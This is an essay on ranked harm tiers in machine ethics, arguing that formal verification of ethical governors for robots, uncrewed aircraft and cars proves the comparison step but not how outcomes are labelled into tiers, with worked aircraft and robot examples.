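# Sorting outcomes into ranked harm tiers: the value judgment that formal verification takes as given

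## Ranked harm tiers and how outcomes are assigned to them

A harm tier is a class of outcomes that a decision rule gives the same rank, such as "harm to people" or "damage to property". Designers of robots, uncrewed aircraft and automated cars have proposed ranked tiers for emergencies in which every available option does some damage. The machine gives priority to avoiding harm to people, then harm to animals, then damage to things. The idea comes from machine ethics, the study of ethical reasoning by computers. Part of its appeal is that computer scientists can prove mathematically that a program follows such a ranking. These proofs start from outcomes that somebody has already labeled, and they don't establish whether a particular outcome belongs under "human harm" or "property damage", which can be hard to decide.

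### Predict, classify, compare

A machine that uses ranked harm tiers predicts the outcome of each option, assigns each predicted outcome to a tier, and compares the options tier by tier. Separate pieces of software can handle these steps. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a "governor", a component that vets a robot's options and keeps only the most ethical. Inside it, a "consequence engine" predicts outcomes, and a separate piece of logic selects the action. The middle step, classification, is easier to overlook because it may consist of only a few definitions in a designer's table.

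The comparison uses lexicographic ordering, so any difference in a higher tier decides the choice, however large the differences in lower tiers. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use later letters only to break ties.

| Option | People injured | Animals killed | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb | 1 | 0 | €0 |
| Fence | 0 | 2 | €1,000 |
| Substation | 0 | 1 | €5,000,000 |

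Lexicographic ordering rules out the kerb because only that option injures a person. The fence and the substation tie at zero injured people, so the number of animals harmed decides between them. The truck therefore drives into the substation to spare one animal, and the €5 million does not affect the choice.

With a weighted sum, the designer instead gives each kind of harm a weight and adds up the total for each outcome. If an injured person counts as 1,000,000, a dead animal as 1,000 and each euro of damage as 1, the kerb scores 1,000,000, the fence 3,000 and the substation 5,001,000. The truck now heads for the fence because it has the lowest total, and the substation ranks last.

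Very unequal weights can make a sum imitate a strict ranking, within limits. In *MoralityGym*, a set of 98 simulated moral dilemmas for learning agents, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) score each agent from 0 to 1 on several ranked norms and combine the scores into a weighted sum. They give the lowest norm a weight of 1. For each higher norm, they add up all the weights below it, add 1, and divide by the smallest difference in score that they care about. With two norms and a smallest difference of 0.01, the higher norm's weight is (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200. A third, higher norm would need a weight of (200 + 1 + 1) / 0.01 = 20,200.

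The method works because the scores have a ceiling. Property damage in euros has no ceiling, so whatever finite weight a designer gives to an injured person, a large enough amount of damage outweighs it. A true lexicographic ordering is "non-Archimedean", meaning that no quantity of the lesser thing adds up to the greater one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for such orderings in AI and likens them to a ladder of moral requirements. In its example, a robot declines to take the car and fetch a coffee because doing so would break the higher requirement not to kill. According to the paper, many ethical theories include claims of strict priority.

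The classification step has a simple mathematical form. Let *O* be the set of outcomes that the machine can predict, and number the tiers from 1, the gravest, to *n*. Classification is then a function

*c* : *O* → {1, 2, …, *n*}

For an option *a*, let *h*ₖ(*a*) be the amount of harm in the predicted outcomes that *c* assigns to tier *k*. The machine prefers *a* to *b* when *h*ₖ(*a*) < *h*ₖ(*b*) at the first tier *k* where these amounts differ.

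"Amount" can mean a count, a sum of money, or just a yes or a no. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives each ethical property a test that returns 1 if an action violates it and 0 if not. The program counts the violations at each priority level and works down from the top. Protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. These numbers only rank the properties, so priority 100 is not twice as valuable as priority 50. With one yes-or-no test per tier, the program could not choose between the truck's two options, the fence and the substation, since both kill an animal and damage property. It would report that its ethical model does not determine the choice.

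Mistakes or disagreements about *c* can matter more under a lexicographic rule than under a weighted sum. Suppose everyone agrees that losing the substation would cause a blackout, and that the blackout would injure one person. If *c* assigns the lost substation to property damage, the truck drives into the substation. If *c* assigns it to harm to people, the truck drives into the fence instead, even though the prediction and the order of the tiers are the same. The weighted sum above picks the fence under either assignment. Reassigning a harm can also change the choice under a weighted sum, but only if the harm is big enough to close the gap between the totals, whereas the size of that gap is irrelevant under a lexicographic rule.

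### Rankings in fiction, aviation and road traffic

The best-known ranking of this kind is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his 1942 short story "Runaround". First, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. A robot that follows these laws strictly will let itself be destroyed to prevent even a minor injury to a human.

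Asimov also imagined robots that keep the same ranking but assign outcomes to it differently. In his later novels, the robots of the planet Solaria obey all three laws, but their makers have taught them that only people with a Solarian accent are human, so they can harm anyone else without breaking the First Law.

Researchers have since used Asimov's laws as a test case, while acknowledging their shortcomings. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an experiment in which a robot predicts that a person will walk towards a hazard and considers points at which to intercept them. A governor ranks the candidate moves by these laws. It measures "harm to a human being" by distance, so one move beats another under the First Law if it keeps the person further from the danger.

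In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues propose four concerns for civilian uncrewed aircraft, ranked from most to least grave: "do not harm people", "do not harm animals", "do not damage self" and "do not damage property". They built a prototype controller and verified some of its choices. They offer the list as an example to show the method in action and do not claim that it is complete.

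Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry figures appointed by the transport minister, published 20 ethical rules. Rule 7 covers hazards that a car cannot avoid despite every precaution, and requires manufacturers to program the car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. The rule does not rank animals against property, but the commission's commentary places highly developed animals above "simple (calculable) damage to property". The commentary also suggests that programmers could justifiably rank death as worse than injury. Read together, these passages yield four tiers, from most to least serious: death, injury, harm to animals, and damage to property.

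### Verification and validation

Dennis and Fisher use "verification" to mean establishing that a system conforms to its specified requirements. In formal verification, engineers write the requirement as a logical formula, write a precise description of the system, and show mathematically that the description satisfies the formula. They may deduce this step by step, as in a textbook proof. Or they may use model checking, in which they build a model that contains every possible run of the system and a program checks the formula against all of them.

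For the traffic lights at a crossroads, the formula might be "the two roads never have a green light at the same time". A model checker works through every state that the lights can reach in the model, and either confirms the formula or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it. Ordinary testing, by contrast, covers only the cases that somebody thought to try. However, a real crossroads may contain things that the model does not.

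For the Asimov robot, the researchers gave the governor every possible combination of labels on two or three candidate moves. For any pair of moves, either one could be better under the First Law, or neither. They proved, for instance, that whenever the robot picks a move that violates the Third Law, every alternative violates the First or the Second. This result about the comparison step provides no evidence about which labelling is right, because it holds for all labellings, including absurd ones.

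Validation means checking that the stated requirement is the one people want. Dennis and Fisher summarize verification as "have we implemented the system correctly?" and validation as "have we implemented the correct system?" They say explicitly that their Asimov work did not validate the ranking against anyone's values.

They also describe a case of their own in which the two differed, though it involves a different kind of ethical rule from a lexicographic ranking. A fire breaks out in the dark in a smart home that can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. The designers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because they consume resources, and people being safe a value of +10. The home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. People needed the lights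 on to see their way out, so the lights were a (very slightly) bad means to a good end, and the home would not evacuate.

The reasoner had applied the principle correctly, but the designers had not foreseen what would result from applying it to their description of the house, and the developers could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means to the evacuation. That repair changes the classification of a consequence in the model, but not the ethical principle.

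Similar worries arise when language models write the formal requirements. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) reports tests of models that translate clinical-trial eligibility criteria into a language for machine-checked proof. The study includes audits so that nobody takes a successful proof as sufficient evidence that the translation kept the meaning.

### Where the label settles the case

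Discussions of ranked systems tend to focus on the order of the tiers. Dennis and Fisher describe a common response to moral disagreement, which is to ask the people affected which values they hold and in what order, and then let them sign off on the result. Drechsler and Plump likewise stress that an institution can change the priorities without changing the reasoning program. This focus is arguably lopsided, because the function *c* settles many choices regardless of how the tiers are ordered, and designers rarely argue for the *c* they adopt.

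The action a ranking favours can depend on how its norms are defined, as one dilemma in *MoralityGym* shows. A runaway trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch that sends the trolley towards three other people, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander and saves the five. Rosen and colleagues consider a ranking that puts "avoid personal harm" above "minimise harm". They count only the push as personal harm, so the ranking favours the switch and three people die. If a designer also counted steering the trolley into three people as personal harm, the same ranking would favour doing nothing, and five people would die. Rosen and colleagues justify their narrower definition by people's psychological aversion to harming someone directly. Someone who rejected that reason would disagree with them about what counts as personal harm, not about the order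 of the norms.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) treats the classification of victims as fundamental because ethical theories prioritise different victims and so evaluate the same harm differently. Drechsler and Plump concede that a formally correct decision may still be inappropriate if the world model labels manipulation as something else. But the word "rarely" needs some care, because many cases are easy. A car that runs over a pedestrian has harmed a person on anybody's account. If nearly all real emergencies were like that, *c* would hardly need defending. The thesis therefore depends on cases near the edges of the tiers, and three edges look especially doubtful.

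The boundary between property and people is unclear when damage to property leads to downstream harm, which is harm to people that follows from an earlier event, such as deaths in a power cut after an aircraft brings down a line. Dennis and Fisher include a field with overhead power lines among an aircraft's options in an emergency landing. They describe the risk of landing there as damage to critical infrastructure and classify it under property. The German commission admits to doubts about its own rule when the damaged property is a road tanker full of oil or a city's power grid.

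Psychological injury may have no tier at all. In Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), a telepathic robot treats hurt feelings as harm under the First Law and lies to people to avoid hurting them. Drechsler and Plump, by contrast, interpret "avoid serious harm" in their table of properties as avoiding serious physical harm, and they offer no argument for the restriction. On that reading, if a near miss leaves a cyclist unbruised but with lasting trauma, the trauma does not count as serious harm, and the comparison leaves it out unless another property covers it.

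Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan violates a concern, not how severely, so a bruise and a death both count simply as harm to people. Taken literally, a single tier for people requires the machine to kill any number of animals, or destroy any amount of property, to prevent one bruise. Designers can avoid this by splitting the tier, ranking death above injury, or serious injury above minor injury. They then have to decide where "serious" begins, and under lexicographic ordering, one injury just above that line outweighs any number just below it. A designer can adopt a medical severity scale, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades single bodily injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), but still has to choose the grade at which the higher tier starts.

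## What a proof about the ranking establishes

Ethan is a prototype programming language that Dennis and colleagues developed in 2013, with certification in mind, for the software in charge of an uncrewed civilian aircraft. Regulators assume that a human pilot will break the Rules of the Air if necessary to save a life. They can't assume this of a program, but a mathematical proof might supply some of the missing assurance. Ethan is a useful example of what such a proof covers because its scenarios are small enough to work through by hand, and then again with one outcome labelled differently.

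### How the aircraft compares plans

An Ethan program describes an agent by its beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in a database, such as "the brakes have failed", which sensors or other software can add and remove. In normal flight the agent uses plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical and comply with the Rules of the Air. Ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no plan for its situation or its plans have failed. The agent then requests new plans from an external planner.

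To compare the new plans, the agent uses an ethical policy, which is a set of concerns with an order of gravity. The concerns come in two forms. Abstract concerns, such as "do not harm people", apply everywhere. (Dennis and colleagues call them "formal", in a sense that has nothing to do with formal verification.) Concrete concerns specify what would breach an abstract one in a particular context, which in the prototype means a phase of flight. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground and be harmless when it is in the air. A designer writes each concrete concern as a triple

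E(*p*, *φ*, *i*)

where *p* is the phase of flight, *φ* is an observable outcome, and *i* is its rank. Higher numbers are graver, so the numbering runs in the opposite direction to the tiers in the function *c* above.

The triple has no slot for the abstract concern. Dennis and colleagues left that link out of the prototype because the designer knows all the contexts in advance and can write the concrete concerns directly. As a result, the program can record that hitting airport hardware has rank 2 during line-up, but not whether this is because hardware is property or because somebody might get hurt without it. The abstract and concrete rankings also don't always agree. In the abstract policy, damage to the aircraft is worse than damage to property, but in the line-up scenario below, damage to airport hardware is worse than damage to the aircraft. There may be a good reason for this, such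 as the role of the hardware in keeping other aircraft safe, but Dennis and colleagues don't give one. If that was the reason, they were treating the hardware as more than property.

The agent sends the planner its goal and the relevant concerns, but not their ranks. The planner returns each new plan with a list of the concerns it might violate. So the planner predicts and classifies outcomes, and the agent only compares the plans. Dennis and colleagues used "hard-coded pseudo-planners" rather than a general planner, writing the plans and labels for each scenario by hand.

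The agent then orders the plans lexicographically by the number of concerns they violate at each rank, starting with the gravest. Two plans that match at every rank are equally ethical. Because the policy ignores degree, a plan that might hit one person and a plan that might hit fifty each violate "do not collide with people" once.

### The four properties

Dennis and colleagues devised three emergencies after discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. They ran the model checker on one of them, in which an unknown aircraft flies straight at the uncrewed one and doesn't give way. The Rules of the Air require a right turn. When that fails, the planner offers three more plans:

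- Turning left breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2).
- Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4).
- An emergency landing also risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4), as well as a collision with objects on the ground (rank 3) and a breach of the 500-feet rule on low flying (rank 2).

The agent turns left first. The intruder matches the turn, so the agent heads back to base.

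In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the check covered every order in which the agent might try its plans. It confirmed four properties, one for each concern. Each property states that whenever the chosen plan violates the concern, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates some concern at least as grave. Each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

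These properties are a little weaker than they look. A faulty agent could try the left turn and then choose the emergency landing over the return to base. The landing is the worse plan, since it violates two extra concerns, but all four properties would still hold because the return to base also violates a rank-4 concern. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same sort can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. This seems right, since the gap is in the comparison step, which can be checked further.

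More checking of that kind would not show whether the labels are right. Dennis and colleagues write that because they can verify adherence to the policy, they can be certain that "the agent will always make the most ethical choices". The model checker tests adherence to the policy, but the claim about ethical choices follows only if the policy and the labels are also right. In the paper, they describe the concerns and policies as "constructed externally".

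### The brake failure with one label changed

In another emergency, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights stand on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The concerns are damage to the aircraft itself (rank 1), collision with airport hardware (2), collision with people (3) and collision with a manned aircraft (4).

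| Route | Possible violations | Original ranks | Ranks if broken lights count as a danger to manned aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Own aircraft, runway lights | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Right | Own aircraft, staff member | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Straight on | Manned aircraft | 4 | 4 |

With the original ranks, the agent turns left into the runway lights because doing so risks nothing more serious than rank 2. Most people would presumably want it to.

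But the designers could have classified damage to runway lights differently. Pilots use the lights to find the edges of the runway at night, and broken glass and metal on a runway can damage the next aircraft that rolls over them. A designer with this in mind might label the left turn as a danger to manned aircraft, which has rank 4. (This variant is invented for illustration. Dennis and colleagues neither proposed it nor ran it, but the result follows from their ordering rule.) The agent would then turn right, towards the staff member. The left turn would go from the best option to the worst, behind even driving straight at the manned aircraft, because those two plans tie at rank 4 and the left turn also puts the uncrewed aircraft at risk.

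The same kind of proof still succeeds. The right turn violates the concern about people, but both alternatives violate the graver concern about manned aircraft. The right turn also violates the concern about the aircraft itself, but both alternatives violate a concern at least as grave. A model checker would therefore report success, using exactly the same formulas, for an aircraft that steers towards a person to avoid some lamps.

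One could object that the new label is perverse, because the danger to later aircraft is remote and the airport could close the runway and sweep it. That argument is reasonable and may well be decisive. But it concerns runways and what should count as endangering an aircraft, and somebody has to make it separately because nothing in the proof bears on it.

The original labels may also contain a slip. There are lights on both sides of the runway, but only the left turn is labelled as affecting airport hardware. Perhaps the right-hand route passes between the lights, but the paper doesn't say so. The omission doesn't affect the original choice, since the right turn was already worse than the left. In the relabelled version, however, if both turns endangered manned aircraft by breaking lights, the agent would continue straight towards the manned aircraft in front of it, because that plan would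 violate the fewest concerns. The proof would succeed with or without the missing label.

### The low-fuel landing

In the remaining scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner's options are a field with overhead power lines, a field with people in it, and an empty public road. The ranks are damage to the aircraft (1), breaking the low-flying rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), damage to critical infrastructure (4) and collision with people (5).

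| Landing site | Original ranks | Ranks if infrastructure damage counts as gravely as harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Empty road | 4, 2 | 5, 2 |

The agent lands on the road because the power-line field ties with the road at rank 4 but is worse at rank 3, and the field with people is worse at rank 5.

In a second invented example, a designer gives damage to critical infrastructure rank 5, thinking that it can kill people. The empty road then ties with the field of people, so the two sites are equally ethical under the ordering rule, and an agent that landed among the people would comply fully with its policy. Neither the number of people in the field nor the chance that damage to the road hurts anybody would make a difference, because the policy does not account for degree.

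The runway change gave a plan a new label and didn't change the ranks, but this one moves a concern up a rank, so the formulas have to change too. The original formula about people would require that whenever the agent endangers people, every alternative does too. It would fail if the agent chose the field with people in it instead of the road. With infrastructure at rank 5, the corresponding formula would treat damage to infrastructure as equally grave, and the check would succeed again.

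The labels in this scenario changed between two published versions. In the 2013 version, the road ranked as the better landing site. When Dennis and Fisher retell the scenario, they use only the four abstract concerns. The power-line field and the road then both violate only "do not damage property", so the two sites tie. Dennis and Fisher were probably simplifying the example for a short paper, but the same researchers still got different rankings from two reasonable descriptions of the same sites.

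### A theorem that fits every labelling

The point behind these examples is general. Let *A* be the set of available options, *c* the classification, and *s* the option that the program selects. The claim that the verifiers want to prove is

no option in *A* beats *s* under the ranking that *c* produces.

The program finds *s* by making the comparison that this claim describes. If the comparison code is correct, the claim is true for any *c*. A successful proof is therefore no reason to prefer one *c* to another. The proof is as likely to succeed if the labels are wrong as if they are right, so it shouldn't change anyone's confidence in them.

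The 2013 check kept the hand-written labels fixed and varied only whether the plans succeeded or failed. Later work on the aircraft example was broader. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023), a set of lecture slides, lists three ways of exploring the example. In one of them, the plans are anonymous and the model checker tries every combination of violated concerns. An anonymous plan has concerns attached to it but no other content, such as runway lights or power lines, so a label cannot misdescribe it.

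An earlier robot controller is a partial exception. In the "consequence engine" that Dennis and colleagues verified in 2015, the classification step is an explicit map from outcomes to whole numbers that represent ethical severity. The suggested values in the underlying scheme were 0 for a person or robot that stays safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. The check covered four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 overall. Dennis and colleagues proved, among other things, that the engine selects an action that leaves the human in the hole only if all the other actions do too.

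That theorem does not hold for every severity map. If a programmer swapped the numbers for a fall and a collision by mistake, the engine would sometimes let a person fall into a hole to prevent a collision, and the check would fail. So a formula that names outcomes can be used to find a label that contradicts it. But whoever writes the formula has to decide that a fall is worse than a collision, which is the same judgment that went into the map, so the check shows only that the formula and the map agree. A designer who held the opposite view would write the opposite formula and prove that instead.

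This kind of agreement is useful because people make mistakes. The Ethan paper's code listing for the brake failure, for example, prints the four ranks in reverse, making damage to the uncrewed aircraft the most serious violation and a collision with a manned aircraft the least serious. This is presumably a misprint, since the prose and the reported left turn both fit the opposite order. An agent that ran the listing as printed would drive straight at the manned aircraft. It would pass a check that took its ranking from the same listing, but fail one written independently from the prose.

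Dennis and colleagues describe the 2015 result in similarly limited terms. They verified that the engine captured the order of priorities they intended, and they acknowledge that their language relies on somebody having already settled suitable priorities elsewhere. They also point out that the engine treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances.

### The Asimov governor and its thresholds

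The Asimov governor described earlier provides the most thorough check over labels. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, tested it with two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot carried the governor and the other played the human. Two objects, A and B, stood at the far side. The experimenters labelled A dangerous and B safe, and the robot with the governor tried to intercept the "human" on its way to A. Object A was not actually dangerous, so the classification was an explicit decision by the experimenters.

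The governor receives labels that compare moves, and the proof covered every possible combination of these labels. Bremner and colleagues say that this makes the verification "agnostic about how the real world might actually behave". With two candidate moves, the model had 1,192 states, and each of three properties, one per law, took 43 to 52 seconds to check. With three moves, the number of combinations grew sharply, and the researchers stopped the run after a week.

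Some of those combinations were incoherent. The first move could be better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. With no best move, the governor selects none. Bremner and colleagues then restricted the inputs to comparisons without such cycles. The three-move model still had 1,708,076 states, and each of the three properties took between 64 and 76 hours to check.

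The restriction doesn't weaken the argument about labels. Any classification that gives every option an amount of harm in each tier produces coherent comparisons, because numerical order can't be circular. So the inputs that remained include the comparisons the robot would have received if the experimenters had designated B as the dangerous object or measured harm in some quite different way, and the governor passes in all of these cases.

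The system's thresholds also classify outcomes. Bremner and colleagues treat two moves as equal under the First Law if both are "good enough", meaning both keep the human beyond a set distance from the danger. In most of the experiments that distance was 1.5 metres. If one move leaves a person 1.2 metres from the hazard and another leaves them 1.8 metres away, a threshold of 1.5 metres makes the second move better under the First Law, and the robot will disobey an order to make the first. With a threshold of 1 metre, both moves are good enough, so the First Law does not favour either and the robot obeys the order. The governor's code and the proof are the same in both cases, since the governor only receives the result of the comparison.

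Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's ethical behaviour lies in the thresholds as well as in the rules, and they argue that clear labels let anyone who inspects the system see the thresholds' effect. In their last experiment they lowered the threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, and halved the distance at which a robot counted as being in danger from 1 metre to 0.5 metres. They did this because an additional rule, which favours arriving early and waiting for the human, needed more room than the arena allowed. The robot then intercepted the "human" much closer to the hazard than before. Such an adjustment is fine in a laboratory demonstration, but it changed what counted as danger for reasons unconnected with anybody's safety, and a proof about the governor would not show the change.

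They also concede that a proof cannot guarantee good behaviour in an unpredictable world, but they think it can establish that the robot acts "for the right reasons". These have to be the reasons in the governor's rules, given the comparisons it receives. In this sense, a robot acts for the right reasons even if it lets a person walk to within 1.2 metres of a hazard because somebody set the threshold at 1 metre.

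### Scenario checks and the stated limits

The people who built these systems can reply that they also run another kind of check. Dennis and Fisher use specific scenarios to test whether the designers chose the correct ethical rules. They regard this as closer to validation than to verification. For the low-fuel landing, they added an empty field, where landing violates no concern, and ran the model checker over every combination of available sites. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. In her slides, Dennis describes this as keeping the plans and their consequences fixed while varying which plans are available.

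Scenario checks test some labels. If the designers of the runway system had checked that the aircraft would break lights rather than endanger a person, the relabelled version would have failed and they would have looked for the cause. Such checks can also expose problems that stakeholders might miss when they approve a list of values, as with the smart home that would not evacuate.

But how much a check reveals depends on the scenario. The check with the empty field is a weak test of the label for infrastructure damage. Choosing the field violates nothing, so the system prefers it to the road whether damage to the road has rank 1, 4 or 5. A check can distinguish two labellings only if it uses a case where they lead to different actions, such as a choice between the road and the field of people. The designers also have to know which action they want. Often they do, and they can then use a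 judgment they are sure of to test a label they hadn't thought much about. But in doubtful cases at the edges of a tier, people may be as unsure about the action as they are about the label. Dennis and Fisher start from the problem that many dilemmas have no agreed answer to check a system against.

Another reply is that nobody claimed more than the proofs establish. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, the extended version of the Ethan work, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim to verify that the agent executes "to the best of its beliefs" the most ethical plan available. This fairly answers the charge that they hid the limit. The phrase "to the best of its beliefs" is even literally correct about labels, since the 2013 prototype stores the concerns that a plan violates as beliefs, in the same database as the belief that the brakes have failed.

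The phrase covers mistaken judgments about harm as well as mistakes of perception, though a reader could easily miss this. A better camera would correct an agent's false belief that a field is empty, but not its belief that a broken runway light is only damage to hardware. Bremner and colleagues mention a method for monitoring a deployed system and reacting when the proof's assumptions no longer hold. Such a monitor could detect that the comparisons have become circular, but not that coherent comparisons rest on a bad definition of danger, because the quality of that definition is not one of the proof's assumptions.

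A proof that covers only the comparison step is still useful. If a verified aircraft turned towards a person, investigators could largely set aside the comparison code and concentrate on the predictions, the labels and the ranks. Bremner and colleagues abandoned an earlier design that combined everything into a single score, partly because it was harder to verify and to understand. The later design makes it easier to see where the labels are used, but it provides no evidence that they are right.

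Dennis and colleagues, who designed Ethan, recognised that labelling remains an unsolved problem when an aircraft enters a context nobody planned for. They suggested giving each context its own agent. An arriving aircraft would send its abstract concerns to this agent, which would reply with the concrete outcomes that breach them there. The aircraft would keep its ranking private, which they present as protecting its "ethical autonomy". They add that both sides would need a shared understanding of the abstract concerns. This condition is hard to meet, and without it, keeping the ranking private offers little protection. An airport's agent that listed broken runway lights as a breach of "do not harm people" could make the aircraft avoid the lights at the expense of every lower-ranked concern, without access to the ranking or any change to it.

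### Formal Raising

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes using ranked, machine-checkable properties throughout the development of an AI model, not just as a filter on the finished product. The paper states plainly that a proof always concerns a specified world model and a chosen specification, and that a correct reasoner can still reach the wrong result in the real world if the system predicts consequences wrongly.

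Their demonstration program, written in C for simplicity, shows how little the comparison step contains. Each action comes with yes-or-no fields, such as whether it causes serious harm or discloses private information. The test for "avoid serious harm" is a single line that returns the value of the serious-harm field. The program never determines whether a harm is serious. Drechsler and Plump point out that it needs no definition of "truth", "privacy" or "autonomy".

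Someone has to choose the definitions, and the example of privacy shows how much they can vary. The table of properties defines privacy as avoiding *unjustified* disclosure of private information, but the corresponding field in the program records disclosure without mentioning justification. In one of Drechsler and Plump's scenarios, somebody needs confidential information in an emergency, and disclosing it would prevent serious harm. They count the disclosure as a violation of privacy, but one that is overridden because avoiding harm has higher priority. Under the table's wording, a justified disclosure would arguably not violate privacy at all. Both readings lead to the same action here, but they could lead to different actions in other cases, such as when the competing property ranks below privacy.

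The limit is clearest in Drechsler and Plump's scenario about manipulation. An AI assistant can steer a user towards a decision with misleading emotional pressure, or it can set out the facts, make a recommendation and leave the decision to the user. The program ranks the second action higher because the first may violate both autonomy (priority 70) and non-manipulation (priority 60). It has no rule for separating good persuasion from bad, because its input fields already contain that distinction. Drechsler and Plump compare this to proofs about computer hardware, which are meaningful only for the design as modelled. Errors in the model "remain outside the proof obligation", meaning what the prover has to show.

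If the fields recorded the emotional pressure as ordinary persuasion, and the two actions did not differ in any other property, the program would report that the ethical model lacks the detail to decide between them. Reporting a tie openly is better than breaking it arbitrarily, as Drechsler and Plump argue. But the report could lead people to look for a missing property when the model already has the right one and the pressure was simply mislabeled.

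A wrong label could also do more lasting damage in Formal Raising than in an aircraft controller, because Drechsler and Plump want to feed the results back into training. They suggest turning evaluated situations into positive and negative examples, or into pairs that show which action is preferable. A model trained on mislabelled situations could learn the mistake and repeat it in new ones. As a partial safeguard, they suggest having language models draft formal properties from policy documents, formal tools check the drafts for consistency and redundancy, and human experts approve the result. That approval covers the properties but not the labels on particular situations, which come from an "abstraction layer" that Drechsler and Plump require but do not build.

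## Whether sorting outcomes into tiers is a value judgment

A correct comparison step passes its proof whatever labels it receives, so the proof leaves open what kind of decision the labelling is. An engineer might regard it as a factual input, like the length of a runway. The argument that it is a moral decision has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The names of the tiers, such as "harm" and "serious injury", are partly evaluative.
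2. In disputed cases, the facts about an outcome do not determine its tier.
3. The tier can determine what the machine does.
4. So whoever assigns a disputed outcome to a tier takes a moral position.

Taking a moral position, in this sense, means choosing a label that someone could reject on moral grounds while accepting the same facts. Designers can do this without noticing. The argument covers only disputed outcomes, so most labels could still be obvious.

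### Words that describe and evaluate

Philosophers call "good", "bad" and "wrong" thin concepts because they evaluate something without saying much about what it is like. Thick concepts, such as "selfish" and "cruel", both describe and evaluate. To call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in some way and that the person put their own interests ahead of other people's. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, Williams thought that the use of these concepts is "guided by the world", because the facts affect when they apply, and also "action-guiding", because they often give someone a reason to act.

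"Harm" seems to fit this description. A rock that falls in an empty desert harms nobody, however much anyone disapproves. But if an option would harm someone, that counts against choosing it. "Serious" is similar, since a serious injury is one that deserves more concern than others.

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it makes an empirical claim about causes or correlations and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. One of her examples is "Living in East Saint Louis harms health". Researchers can test this with data, but only after somebody has decided what it takes to be healthy. A planner's label that a landing is harmful to people is also a mixed claim, because it combines a prediction of what the landing will cause with a definition of harm.

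One reply is that designers can separate the description from the evaluation by replacing "serious harm" with, for example, "a broken bone or worse", which leaves the planner with a purely factual question. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible for thick concepts in general. Williams and Hilary Putnam thought that the two elements are fused. John McDowell argued that an outsider who could not imagine a community's moral outlook could not predict how its members apply their moral terms to new cases. If he is right, no descriptive definition in a designer's table will match "harm" in every new case. Others, including R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, thought that the elements can be separated, at least in principle.

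The argument about tiers doesn't depend on whether the elements can be separated. Suppose they can. Ernest Nagel, whose 1961 book *The Structure of Science* defended an ethically neutral science, distinguished "appraising" from "estimating". People appraise when they endorse a standard and judge something by it. They estimate when they judge how far something has the features the standard mentions, whether or not they endorse the standard. On this view, the planner's label is only an estimate. It amounts to "if human harm means a broken bone or worse, this landing causes human harm".

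Alexandrova replies that this moves the value judgment to the choice of definition. Scientists could adopt the community's definition, but members of a community disagree, and any method of settling their disagreement is normative. They could instead report results for every definition, but there are too many, and selecting among them requires a value judgment. This second option is even less useful for a machine, because an aircraft has to land in one place, whereas a psychologist can publish three results for three definitions of well-being.

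The first premise also matters less than it seems. If a designer renamed the tiers "A" and "B", the names would no longer be evaluative, but the designer would still have to decide which outcomes go into A, knowing that A outranks everything in B. The evaluative names help explain why people argue about the labels, and perhaps also why designers feel little need to defend them, since an outcome under the heading "harm to people" looks as if it belongs at the top.

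### Being worse off than otherwise

If philosophers had an agreed account of harm, designers could try to read the labels off it. The best-known candidate is the counterfactual comparative account. Nathan Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends it against two standard objections. Let *W*(*S*) be how well off a person *S* is. Then

event *e* harms *S* if and only if *W*(*S*) with *e* < *W*(*S*) without *e*

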